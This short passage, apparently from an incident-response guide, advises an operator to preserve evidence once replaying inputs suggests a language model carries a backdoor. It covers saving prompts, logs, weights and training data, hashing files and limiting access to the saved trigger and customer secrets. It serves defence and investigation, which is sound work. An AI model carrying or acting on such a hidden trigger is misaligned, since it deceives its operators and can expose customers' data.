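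The operator should start saving evidence as soon as a replay points to a backdoor, because many providers delete their logs after 30 days. It should keep the original prompts and replies, account records, copies of any web pages involved, the replay results and, if it has them, the model's weights and the relevant training data. Recording a hash of each file would let investigators confirm later that nobody had changed it. The saved files will contain a working trigger and perhaps customers' secrets, so only the investigators should have access.
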